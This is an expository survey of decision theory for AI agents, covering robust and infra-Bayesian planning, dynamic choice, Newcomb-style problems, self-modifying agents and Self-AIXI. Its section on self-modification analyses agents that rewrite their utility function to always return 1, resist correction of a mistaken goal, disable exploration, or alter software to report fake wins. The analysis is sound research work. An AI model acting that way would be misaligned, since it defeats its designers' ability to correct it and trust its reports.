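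Suppose the recycling robot knows only that β, the probability that its battery survives a search on a low charge, is between 0.5 and 0.9. The worst case for searching is β = 0.5, so the robust robot recharges when its battery is low. The table compares its expected return with that of a robot that is certain β = 0.9 and keeps searching. Both start with a high battery, and the rewards and discounting are the same as before.

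| Robot | True β = 0.5 | True β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that β = 0.9 | 8.75 | 16.5 |
| Robust | 13.8 | 13.8 |

The robust robot loses 2.7 by being cautious if β is really 0.9. This is less than the 5 that the other robot loses by being wrongly certain if β is really 0.5. But the robust robot never searches on a low battery, so it never finds out what β is.

Most research on learning in robust Markov decision processes assumes that the agent trains in a simulator and that the real world differs from the simulator by a limited amount. The set P(s, a) then contains every distribution within some distance of the simulator's. Appel and Kosoy point out that this still requires the simulator to be fairly accurate and to be in the agent's hypothesis class itself.

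### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which extends worst-case planning to agents that learn from the real world. It builds on the older tradition of imprecise probability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns each action a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. A convex set includes every mixture of its members. Adding mixtures never changes the worst case, because a mixture's expected value lies between those of its parts.

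The expected value of a quantity f under a credal set Ψ is the lowest expected value that any member gives:

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

The agent follows the maximin rule, choosing the action for which this minimum is highest. Uncertainty about which member of the set is correct is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty without them.

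Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probability distributions describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. The people in the house are harder to predict and may react to what the robot did earlier, so the robot models them with a set of distributions.

#### Example: a bet with one part left open

Gelb describes a bet in which the agent can model only part of the situation. There are two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A character called Omega, who can predict both the answers and the agent's bets, asks one of the questions. The agent may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong bet loses $1.

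Bob, a Bayesian, wins $1.10 if he answers Omega's question correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't. He thinks he has a 50% chance of winning any bet, which would make it worth 5 cents on average, so he bets. But he would be right about both of the questions Omega can choose from only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega asks one that he will get wrong. His true expected payoff is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents per bet.

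A different prior would not help Bob as long as he assumes that his bet has no influence on the question or its answer. Whichever question Omega asks, any single distribution makes either yes or no at least 50% likely, so one of the bets always looks profitable.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses the same probabilities for the answers but leaves open how Omega chooses the question. Her credal set contains a distribution for every way Omega might choose. Every plan that involves betting loses money under at least one of these distributions, while declining is worth 0 under all of them, so she declines. This assumes Omega can also predict the toss of any coin Ingrid might use to pick her answer. If the coin were hidden from Omega, she could answer at random and gain 5 cents per bet on average.

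#### How an infra-Bayesian agent updates

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. Combined with the maximin rule, this can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 blue or green balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins $1 if it is green. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball is not green and bets on red or blue, winning $1 if it is right.

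Before the draw, the best plan is to bet on blue. The agent then wins on all 60 balls that are not red, so its chance of winning is 2/3 whatever the proportion of blue to green. If it plans to bet on red, its chance of winning could be as low as 1/3, because there may be no green balls.

Now suppose the agent learns that the ball is not green. If it updates each distribution separately, the probability of blue could be as low as 0, because all 60 balls might have been green. The probability of red is at least 1/3, so the agent switches to red.

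The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping track of what the agent would have won if the ball had been green. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is a fixed amount of value. After the agent observes an event L, the pair becomes

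( λμ restricted to L, b + the expected value under λμ of the outcomes outside L )

If there are g green balls, the fixed amount is g/90. Betting on blue adds (60 − g)/90, for a total of 2/3 whatever g is. Betting on red adds 30/90, for a total that could be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore still prefers blue. The update then rescales these values without changing their order. The rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating when a set has only one member.

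### Regret bounds without a complete model

An infra-Bayesian agent can have many hypotheses and learn which of them hold. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis M is true if the environment's distribution always stays within the set that M assigns to the agent's action. The environment may still change over time or react to the agent. Several hypotheses can be true at once, such as a vague one and a precise one.

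Write f(a) for the lowest expected reward that M allows for action a. The regret of an agent over T rounds is

REG = max over environments consistent with M of [ T × max over a of f(a) − expected total reward ]

This standard compares the agent with the best reward that M guarantees, not with the best policy for the true environment. It is deliberately weaker because, for some robust Markov decision processes, regret compared with the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

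An agent with low regret on every hypothesis eventually gets at least about as much reward as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. For example, suppose one action yields an average reward of at least 0.4 and another yields at least 0.7. If both of these claims are among the agent's hypotheses, it will eventually average about 0.7 or more, even if it never learns how the rewards come about.

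Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved bounds of this kind for an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with fixed but unknown credal sets. For one family of these problems, the bound grew with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypothesis class. Appel and Kosoy reduced this growth from quadratic to linear.

Their method forms predictions with a simulated betting market:

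1. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's predictions.
2. If a hypothesis is true and the odds stray outside its set, its bettor makes money on average.
3. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep profiting forever, so the odds cannot keep straying far from any true hypothesis.
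4. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when rewards fall short of the predictions, which prevents lasting overoptimism.

The agent then chooses actions that should either earn close to the guaranteed reward or show which hypotheses are wrong.

For robust Markov decision processes with H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, regret grows no faster than H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). With 1,000 times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret per episode falls by a factor of about 32, compared with 10 for the old one. The new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it improves on the old one only when there are enough episodes. The algorithm is also too slow for practical use, and Appel and Kosoy don't settle whether a fast one could achieve the same bound.

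### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and measured how much reward it lost by being cautious. It repeatedly chose between two actions, one of which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the action with the 0.7 probability also had some chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was risky, while Bayesian agents gave this a prior probability. The table shows results for agents that always chose the action they rated highest.

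| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior. Compared with a Bayesian agent whose prior was accurate, it did no better in risky worlds and much worse in mostly safe ones. Whether its caution helps overall depends on how likely the designer is to get the prior badly wrong.

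Caution can also stop an agent from exploring. In the earlier example where the agent could return to the safe action, a Bayesian agent tried the unknown action even when it thought success unlikely. A maximin agent with both the good and bad cases in one credal set evaluates actions only by the bad case. There, trying the unknown action is worth 4.5 and staying safe is worth 5, so the agent never tries it.

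Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent should assume the worst only about what it cannot learn. If the good and bad cases are separate hypotheses, the agent must try the unknown action to have low regret on both. Nor does it need to constantly prepare for the ceiling to collapse, because it can learn a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a collapse.

An agent can still choose between actions when one of its hypotheses allows anything at all to happen. Suppose the agent gives that hypothesis a weight of 5% and an ordinary hypothesis a weight of 95%. If the worst case under the first hypothesis has a value of 0 whatever the agent does, that hypothesis adds 0.05 × 0 to the value of every action and does not affect the choice.

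This reply does not work for permanent traps. If trying the unknown action might ruin the agent forever, no policy has low regret on both hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy's framework avoids the problem because each true hypothesis guarantees the same minimum reward in every round, whatever mistakes the agent made earlier.

Critics also object that the choice of set can be as arbitrary as the choice of prior. In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, the probability of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for one action and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the second action, because the lowest probability of a reward was 0.4 for that action and 0.3 for the first. If the lower limit for the second action had been 0.2, the agent would have taken the first. The Bayesian agents did worse in the worst case, but Aryal and colleagues had given them priors concentrated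 on single corners of the allowed range. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have made the same choice as the infra-Bayesian one.

People who agree on the set of distributions may still disagree about which decision rule to apply to it. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg (2013) reports no consensus and names a proposal by the philosopher Isaac Levi as the leading contender. Levi's rule allows any action that maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. In Aryal and colleagues' experiment it allows both actions, since each is better for some of the permitted probabilities. The maximin rule selects a single action except in ties, and guarantees a minimum expected reward under every distribution in the set.

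That minimum holds only if the set contains the true distribution, which is a weaker requirement than including the exact environment in the hypothesis class. A designer who is unsure which set to use can include many sets as separate hypotheses and let the agent learn which ones hold. The class must still contain a true hypothesis that is precise enough to guarantee a good reward. It is an open question whether hypotheses simple enough to learn would be precise enough in an environment as complicated as the real world.

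## What planning assumes about the agent's later choices

An agent that plans ahead has to predict its own actions as well as its environment. The recycling robot with a fault was wrong only about its own later actions, and that error led it to choose badly. Most planning methods rule out this mistake by assuming that the agent will keep choosing whatever is best by its present standards.

### How backward induction values a later choice

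Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the assumption explicitly. Tarsney represents a series of decisions as a tree. At some points in the tree the agent picks a branch, at others chance picks one with a fixed probability, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy tells the agent what to do at each of its choices. The value of a tree t is the highest expected utility that any strategy can achieve in it:

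u(t) = max over strategies s of Σ P(outcome | t, s) × u(outcome)

The agent can calculate this by backward induction. It starts with the last choices in the tree and replaces each with the value of its best option. It then repeats this for the choices one step earlier, and so on back to the present. The Bellman equation expresses this procedure as a formula.

The number u(t) is the true value of reaching t only if the agent will still be maximising the same utility function when it gets there. Suppose an agent values outcome x at 8 and outcome y at 2 today, but will prefer y tomorrow. Backward induction with today's utilities values tomorrow's choice between x and y at 8. But the agent will pick y, so the choice is worth 2 by today's utilities, and the agent should accept a guaranteed outcome worth 5 instead.

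Tarsney's agent also ranks branches without regard to its own past choices or to the rest of the tree. Not everyone accepts that a rational agent must do this.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan today will follow it later, even if everything turns out as expected. He concluded that people generally will not. Theorists now distinguish three ways of planning:

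- A **naive chooser** plans as if its later self will follow today's plan, but chooses afresh at each step.
- A **sophisticated chooser** predicts what its later self will choose and plans around that prediction.
- A **resolute chooser** picks the best whole plan at the start and keeps to it.

Strotz described naive and sophisticated choice. He called people who fail to foresee their own changes of plan "spendthrifts", and used "consistent planning" to mean choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. The economist Peter Hammond studied the problem in *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice* (1976). The philosopher Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), credited Strotz with distinguishing naive (or "myopic") from sophisticated choice, and argued that resolute choice can be rational too.

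#### Example: a prize that grows

Suppose a person counts any future benefit at half its value, however far away it is. She can collect a prize only once, and it is worth 3 on Monday, 5 on Tuesday and 8 on Wednesday.

| | Collect on Monday | Collect on Tuesday | Collect on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value as seen on Monday | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Value as seen on Tuesday | – | 5 | 4 |

On Monday the best plan is to wait until Wednesday. If she is naive, she waits on Monday, changes her mind on Tuesday and collects 5. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that if she waited she would collect the 5 on Tuesday. On Monday that 5 is worth only 2.5 to her, so she takes the 3 immediately. If she is resolute, she waits until Wednesday and collects 8.

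By Monday's standards, the naive result is worth 2.5, the sophisticated result 3 and the resolute result 4. But without discounting, the naive chooser's prize is worth 5 and the sophisticated chooser's 3. Strotz saw no easy way to decide which day's standards should count. He compared a person over time to an endless series of individuals, and thought weighing their interests raised the same problems as weighing the interests of different people.

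### Why the three usually agree

Strotz showed that the conflict disappears if the person discounts at a constant rate. Let λ(d) be the weight that she gives to a benefit d days away. As each day passes, the delays to all future dates shrink by one day. Her plan survives only if this leaves the relative weights of those dates unchanged, which requires the ratio λ(d + 1) / λ(d) to be the same for every d. The weight must therefore have the form

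λ(d) = k^d

for some constant k. This is exponential discounting, the kind that γ produces in the Bellman equation. Strotz called it the "harmony case". If the person with the prize multiplied values by 0.7 for each day of delay, Monday's values would be 3, 3.5 and 3.92. On Tuesday, collecting at once would be worth 5 and waiting would be worth 5.6. All three kinds of chooser would wait until Wednesday.

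The requirement applies only to discounting for delay. Strotz mentions a person who especially enjoys champagne on his birthday. The extra weight belongs to a calendar date, so it stays the same as the date approaches and causes no conflict.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that an agent that doesn't discount future rewards can also have plans that conflict with its later choices, if it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose a prize grows by 1 each day, and an agent cares equally about today and tomorrow but not about any later day. Each day, planning to collect tomorrow is better than collecting today, so a naive agent never collects. An agent that cares about every day up to a fixed final day would plan to collect on that day, and would do so.

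In an ordinary decision problem, even one with chance events, naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers all get the same expected utility and can act differently only if there is a tie. A plan's expected utility has a separate term for each situation that might arise, and the agent's choice in one situation affects only that situation's term. The best overall plan therefore contains the best choice in every situation with positive probability, and an agent that updates by Bayes' rule will still consider that choice the best when the situation arises.

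The argument fails if the agent evaluates plans by their worst case, because a minimum is not a sum of separate terms. This is why the agent with the urn switched its bet from blue to red when it updated each probability distribution separately. The argument also fails if someone else predicts the agent's choices, because what the agent would do in one situation can then affect, or be evidence about, what it receives in another.

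Economists have studied which other preferences allow a stable plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) identifies cases with a single good in which tastes change but naive and sophisticated consumers still follow the same plan. An unchanging utility function can then describe their behaviour. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) reports that no standard model for general choices can combine stable plans, separate attitudes to time and risk, and indifference to when the agent learns a gamble's outcome.

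### Pay for Ignorance

A predictor can make the three kinds of chooser disagree even if the agent's utility function never changes. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives an example called Pay for Ignorance. An agent named Sia wants only paperclips, and each extra one is worth as much to her as the last. She makes two choices:

1. She can give up 90 paperclips or keep them.
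2. She can then give up 1 more paperclip or keep it.

A predictor has already analysed Sia's program and forecast her second choice. If it forecast that she would give up the 1 paperclip, it awarded her 100 paperclips in advance. The predictor tells her its forecast before her second choice if she keeps the 90 paperclips, but not if she gives them up. The predictor is never wrong, and Sia knows all of this.

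The second choice is a version of Newcomb's problem. Gallow assumes that Sia follows evidential decision theory, so what she does depends on whether she knows the forecast. If she doesn't know it, giving up the paperclip is evidence that she has received the 100. If she does, her choice is no further evidence about the award, and keeping the paperclip leaves her better off by 1.

Her best plan is to keep the 90, learn the forecast, and give up the 1 paperclip anyway. She would then expect a net gain of 99. The three kinds of chooser get these results.

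| Chooser | First choice | Second choice | Net paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps the 90 | Keeps the 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Gives up 90 | Gives up 1 | 9 |
| Resolute | Keeps the 90 | Gives up 1 | 99 |

A sophisticated Sia knows that she will not carry out the best plan once she hears the forecast. She expects 0 if she hears it and 9 if she doesn't, so she gives up 90 paperclips to avoid free information. Free information never lowers an agent's expected utility in an ordinary decision problem, but it does here because the predictor's forecast includes Sia's response to the information.

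Defenders of resolute choice can point to the 90 paperclips that the sophisticated Sia loses. Their opponents can reply that once Sia knows the forecast, giving up a paperclip gets her nothing, and that because she wants only paperclips, her earlier plan has no value of its own.

Gallow adds that a resolute evidential Sia would keep the paperclip if someone placed her directly at the second choice, knowing the forecast but having had no chance to plan. Two agents with the same beliefs, desires and options can therefore act differently because their histories differ. McClennen accepts this consequence, but it conflicts with the assumption, which Tarsney's agent follows, that an agent should consider only what lies ahead. Gallow calls the sophisticated view orthodox.

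### Binding one's later self

An agent that can remove its own later options can get the benefits of resolute choice without being resolute. Strotz opened his article with Ulysses, who tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Gallow points out that if Sia could give herself an intention she was unable to revise, she would behave exactly like a resolute chooser. But she would keep to her plan because she had no choice, whereas a resolute agent keeps to its plan despite being able to abandon it.

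People often have to give something up to bind their later choices. On Monday, the person with the growing prize values it at 4 if she waits until Wednesday and at 3 if she collects it at once, so she would give up as much as 1 to make sure she waits. Strotz thought many familiar arrangements served this purpose, such as savings plans with poor rates of return. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.

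Strotz thought people would bind themselves more often if they were certain of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are uncertain, they also give things up to keep their options open. An agent that is unsure how its circumstances will change has to weigh the value of keeping its options open against the risk that it will later choose badly.

A causal decision theorist can have a reason to commit itself to taking one box before it faces Newcomb's problem. In an example from Everitt, Leike and Hutter, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The second box adds only $1,000, so an agent that has signed will prefer to take one box.

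A causal agent that signs before the prediction can cause the predictor to expect one box, so signing is worth $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $700,000. Everitt, Leike and Hutter assume that an agent that hasn't signed thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, which makes taking both boxes worth $501,000. The causal agent therefore signs. If the predictor has already made its prediction, signing cannot affect it, and the causal agent refuses. An evidential agent refuses in both cases, because it expects to take one box anyway and values that at $990,000 when the predictor is right 99% of the time.

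### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A program that can edit its own code can restrict its later choices more tightly than any contract could, but it might also damage itself or replace its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether the program makes such changes depends on how it calculates expected utility.

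In this model of self-modification, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. An agent can leave itself unchanged by selecting the one it already has. The model allows any modification at any time, which overstates what most real agents could do. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because a learning algorithm is a fixed rule that turns histories into actions.

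Everitt, Filan and colleagues define three value functions. In these, u and π are the current utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ are those in force after action a. The symbol h′ is the history after the action and the resulting observation, and E is the average over possible observations.

- **Hedonistic:** Q(h, a) = E[ u′(h′) + γ V^π(h′) ]
- **Ignorant:** Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ V^π(h′) ]
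- **Realistic:** Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ V^π′(h′) ]

A hedonistic agent judges each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Ignorant and realistic agents judge the whole future with their current utility function. An ignorant agent expects to keep following its current policy however it modifies itself, while a realistic agent expects to follow the policy it selects.

#### Example: a chess program with a bug

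Suppose a program earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step for playing chess well. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After the replacement, every move would have the same utility, so maximising utility would no longer require playing well.

Suppose good play earns 0.8 per step, careless play earns 0.1, and γ = 0.9. The program makes a good move at the present step whether or not it uses the bug. The table shows the value of using the bug and of leaving it alone under each value function.

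| Value function | Use the bug | Leave it alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 8 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 1.7 | 8 | Leaves it alone |

Only the realistic agent gets the consequences right by the designer's standards. The bug leads to one step of good play and then careless play forever, which is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 in actual chess rewards.

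#### What the theorems establish

**Hedonistic agents modify themselves.** Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that always selecting a utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent, because it gives the highest possible value, 1 / (1 − γ), in every environment. This remains true if the agent correctly predicts how its later behaviour will change, since the new utility function returns 1 whatever the agent does. Some such agents might then care only about surviving to enjoy their high utility, while others might not care whether anyone shut them down.

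**Ignorant agents may modify themselves.** If two policies differ only in a self-modification at one step, their ignorant values are equal, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid the modification and may damage itself by accident. For example, a Mars rover might drive into a rock and break its computer. Agents designed as if they were outside their environment usually have this problem, because their models contain no way for an action to change the agent. Their mistake resembles a naive chooser's, since they expect today's policy to govern actions it will not control.

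**Realistic agents make only harmless modifications.** If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every action it later takes will be as good as the original policy's action, judged by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers selecting a policy that would act badly after some possible observation. Selecting that policy would lower its expected utility compared with keeping the original one, so the choice would not be optimal. The same argument applies at the next step.

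The third theorem covers only situations that the agent will reach. The agent may select a policy that would behave badly after actions it will never take. It may also make useful changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, but this is also true of ignorant agents. The third theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy.

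#### What goal preservation requires

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals would be more likely to achieve them. According to Everitt, Filan and colleagues, this holds only if the agent can foresee the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. Their theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each modification will do, and they leave to later work the case where it has to learn this.

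The theorem also depends on the conditions that make naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers agree. One is a constant discount factor. The person with the growing prize, who does not discount in this way, would rewrite herself on Monday to make sure she waited until Wednesday. Everitt, Filan and colleagues also assume that an agent's modifications do not affect its observations, which excludes a predictor that reads the agent's code. If a causal agent knew that such a predictor was about to fill the boxes in Newcomb's problem, it would gain by rewriting itself to take one box.

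A designer does not always want an agent to preserve its goals. If the original utility function contains a mistake, a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it. If the designer intends the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove exploration its designer added, such as Thompson sampling, because exploring lowers its expected utility. The theorem also does not rule out tampering with the world outside the agent's own code. The chess program could leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard software to report wins that never happened.

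### Planned actions as evidence

An evidential agent that plans several steps ahead could use either its next action alone or its whole plan as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter show that these two approaches are different decision theories.

They give the agent an environment model μ that includes a hidden state, such as the contents of a closed box or an undetected illness. The model also gives probabilities for the agent's own actions, so it contains a self-model. If the agent takes action a after history h, it values its policy π by one of two rules, where e is the next observation and u(e) is its utility:

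- **Action-evidential:** V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) × ( u(e) + V(h, a, e) )
- **Policy-evidential:** V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a, later actions follow π) × ( u(e) + V(h, a, e) )

Both rules apply until the end of a fixed lifetime. Both also require the agent to be willing to carry out its policy at every later step, so they are forms of sophisticated choice.

Causal decision theory has only one extension. A causal agent calculates what would happen if something outside the usual causes set its action, and such an intervention is not evidence about the hidden state. Everitt, Leike and Hutter prove that intervening on the whole policy therefore gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next action.

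#### Example: the parasite and the kitten

An agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that will make it ill, at a cost of 10. It can pay a doctor 4 to remove the parasite. If it doesn't see the doctor, it always meets a kitten when healthy and meets one 20% of the time when infected. Petting the kitten is worth 1 and has no effect on health, but the parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. According to the agent's model, an infected agent that meets a kitten pets it 80% of the time, and a healthy agent does so 20% of the time.

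Both evidential agents would refuse to pet a kitten, because petting it would be evidence of infection. They disagree about when refusing counts as evidence that they are not infected.

The policy-evidential agent immediately counts its planned action as evidence about whether it is infected. In the model, a healthy agent has an 80% chance of following a plan not to pet the kitten, and an infected agent has a 44% chance. If no kitten appears, the second action has no effect, and the model gives each option a 50% chance. Planning not to pet therefore lowers the probability the agent assigns to being infected from 50% to 35%.

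The action-evidential agent counts the refusal only in the branch where it has met a kitten. It calculates a 40% chance of being infected and meeting no kitten. In the other 60% of cases, it meets a kitten, refuses to pet it, and considers itself only about 5% likely to be infected. These cases add about 3 percentage points, so its total chance of infection is 43%.

| Agent | Probability of illness without the doctor | Value without the doctor | Value with the doctor | Choice |
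|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | 43% | −4.3 | −4 | Sees the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | 35% | −3.5 | −4 | Does not |
| Causal | 50% | −4.4 | −4 | Sees the doctor |

The causal agent would pet the kitten if it met one, which adds 0.6 to its value if it doesn't see the doctor. It still sees the doctor, because neither its actions nor its plans reduce its estimate of the risk.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter argue that a policy-evidential agent usually cannot make an unwelcome event seem less likely by planning to react to it in a strange way. Suppose the agent planned to do something very out of character if it rained, and treated this plan as evidence against rain. If it did rain, the agent would usually have no reason to carry out the plan, so the plan fails the requirement that the agent be willing to follow it.

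#### Looking into the box

The same requirement matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An agent that looks can no longer treat its choice as evidence about what the box contains. The two evidential agents would then take both boxes, which gives them $1,000 more whatever they saw.

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the policy-evidential rule assigns $990,000 to taking one box, whether or not the agent looks first. But the agent would abandon a plan to look and then take one box, so it avoids looking. A resolute agent using the same rule could look and still take one box, so treating a plan as evidence is different from being committed to it. The action-evidential agent also avoids looking, because its rule assigns only $500,000 to looking and then taking one box.

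All these calculations depend on the probabilities the model assigns to the agent's own actions. Everitt, Leike and Hutter supply these probabilities and require each to be positive, since an agent cannot calculate what an action would be evidence of if it considers the action impossible. They acknowledge that the model will not match the agent's actual behaviour. In the kitten example, an infected agent probably pets the kitten under the model, but an evidential agent always refuses, infected or not. If the agent learned this about itself, its refusal would no longer be evidence that it was healthy.

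## Agents that learn to predict their own behaviour

Everitt, Leike and Hutter gave their evidential agents fixed probabilities for their own actions, but the agents' behaviour did not match those probabilities. An agent could instead learn its self-model from its past actions, just as it learns about its environment from observations. A sophisticated chooser, by contrast, works out its later choices from preferences it already knows.

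### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent called Self-AIXI that has two sets of hypotheses. One is a set of possible environments, which it combines into the mixture ξ as AIXI does. The other is a set of policies that it might itself be following. It gives each policy π a weight ω(π) and predicts its next action with the weighted average:

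ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) × π(a | h)

After acting, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, so policies that predict its behaviour well gain weight.

The value of an action is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and behaves as ζ predicts afterwards:

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) × ( r + γ Σ ζ(a′ | h′) × Q(h′, a′) )

Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. Its equation for Q averages over the later action a′ using its self-model ζ, where AIXI's equation takes the maximum over a′. AIXI therefore assumes that it will choose the best later action, while Self-AIXI assumes only that it will do what its self-model predicts.

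#### Example: a robot that learns its own habits

Suppose the recycling robot's battery is low. The robot knows that β = 0.5, but at first expects that it will always search. If it always searches afterwards, searching now is worth 6.25 and recharging now is worth 0.9 × 8.75 ≈ 7.9, so it recharges, contrary to its prediction.

The robot's self-model then shifts towards policies that recharge. Once the robot expects to recharge every time, the value it gives to a high battery rises from 8.75 to 13.8, which is the value under the best policy. The robot has found this policy without planning more than one action ahead.

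#### The link to AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind, improve in a similar way. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a search looks ahead to find a better one. In a step called distillation, training then adjusts the network to predict the move that the search chose, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Meulemans and colleagues explain that once the network imitates a search k steps deep, a further k-step search on top of it is effectively 2k steps deep.

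Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of why distillation works. AIXI plans from scratch after every observation, while Self-AIXI stores the results of past choices in its self-model. When the researchers compared simple approximations of the two agents in five small environments, the Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

### Sink or swim

In some situations this improvement never starts. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an agent that wants to move from one island to another. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

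Suppose that staying is worth 0.5, crossing is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. Let q be the probability that the agent's self-model gives to swimming, if it jumps. Jumping is then worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

so the agent jumps only if q is more than 0.5. With q = 0.4, it stays.

If the agent were in the water, it would certainly swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0. Its self-model is therefore badly wrong, but the agent cannot correct it from its experience on land, just as AIXI cannot use its experience to correct its beliefs about actions it never takes. AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will choose the better action once it is in the water.

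The recycling robot can get stuck in the same way if it starts with a high battery. Because it expects to search when the battery is low, it values searching now at 8.75 and waiting now at 8.9. It waits, so its battery stays high and it never discovers that it would have recharged. It gets a return of 10 instead of 13.8.

#### Jumping as evidence about oneself

The probability q must be conditional on the agent having jumped. Suppose the agent considers two policies. The confident policy jumps 30% of the time and always swims, while the poor policy jumps 10% of the time and always sinks. If the agent gives the confident policy a weight of 0.4, jumping would raise that weight to 0.67. The agent therefore jumps, although it would have stayed if it had used 0.4.

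Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that one equation in Catt and colleagues' paper omits this update. Taken literally, that equation would make Self-AIXI reason causally about its next action instead of evidentially. Wyeth and colleagues think the omission was unintended, since it conflicts with the rest of the paper.

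### Does Self-AIXI converge to AIXI?

Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. Their proof has three steps:

1. If the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers, its predictions of its own behaviour become accurate along the history it generates.
2. The agent then expects to gain almost nothing by choosing the best next action instead of following its self-model, because its self-model already predicts that choice.
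3. If no single change of action would help, no longer plan would help either.

The first step requires a grain of truth about the agent itself, which is circular in the same way as AIQI's condition. Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of policies that satisfies this requirement, but Wyeth and colleagues later did, using reflective oracles.

#### The disputed assumption

The third step fails in the island example. The agent estimates that no single change of action would help but that jumping and then swimming would double its reward. Catt and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition that they call "sensible off-policy" and Wyeth calls "reasonable off-policy".

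The condition compares the agent's shortfall after different actions, where the shortfall is the gap between the best value it could achieve and the value of its own policy. On average, the largest shortfall that any next action would leave must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action the agent chooses. With γ = 0.9, it can be only about 11% larger. The agent must therefore be almost as good at continuing from actions it avoids as from actions it takes.

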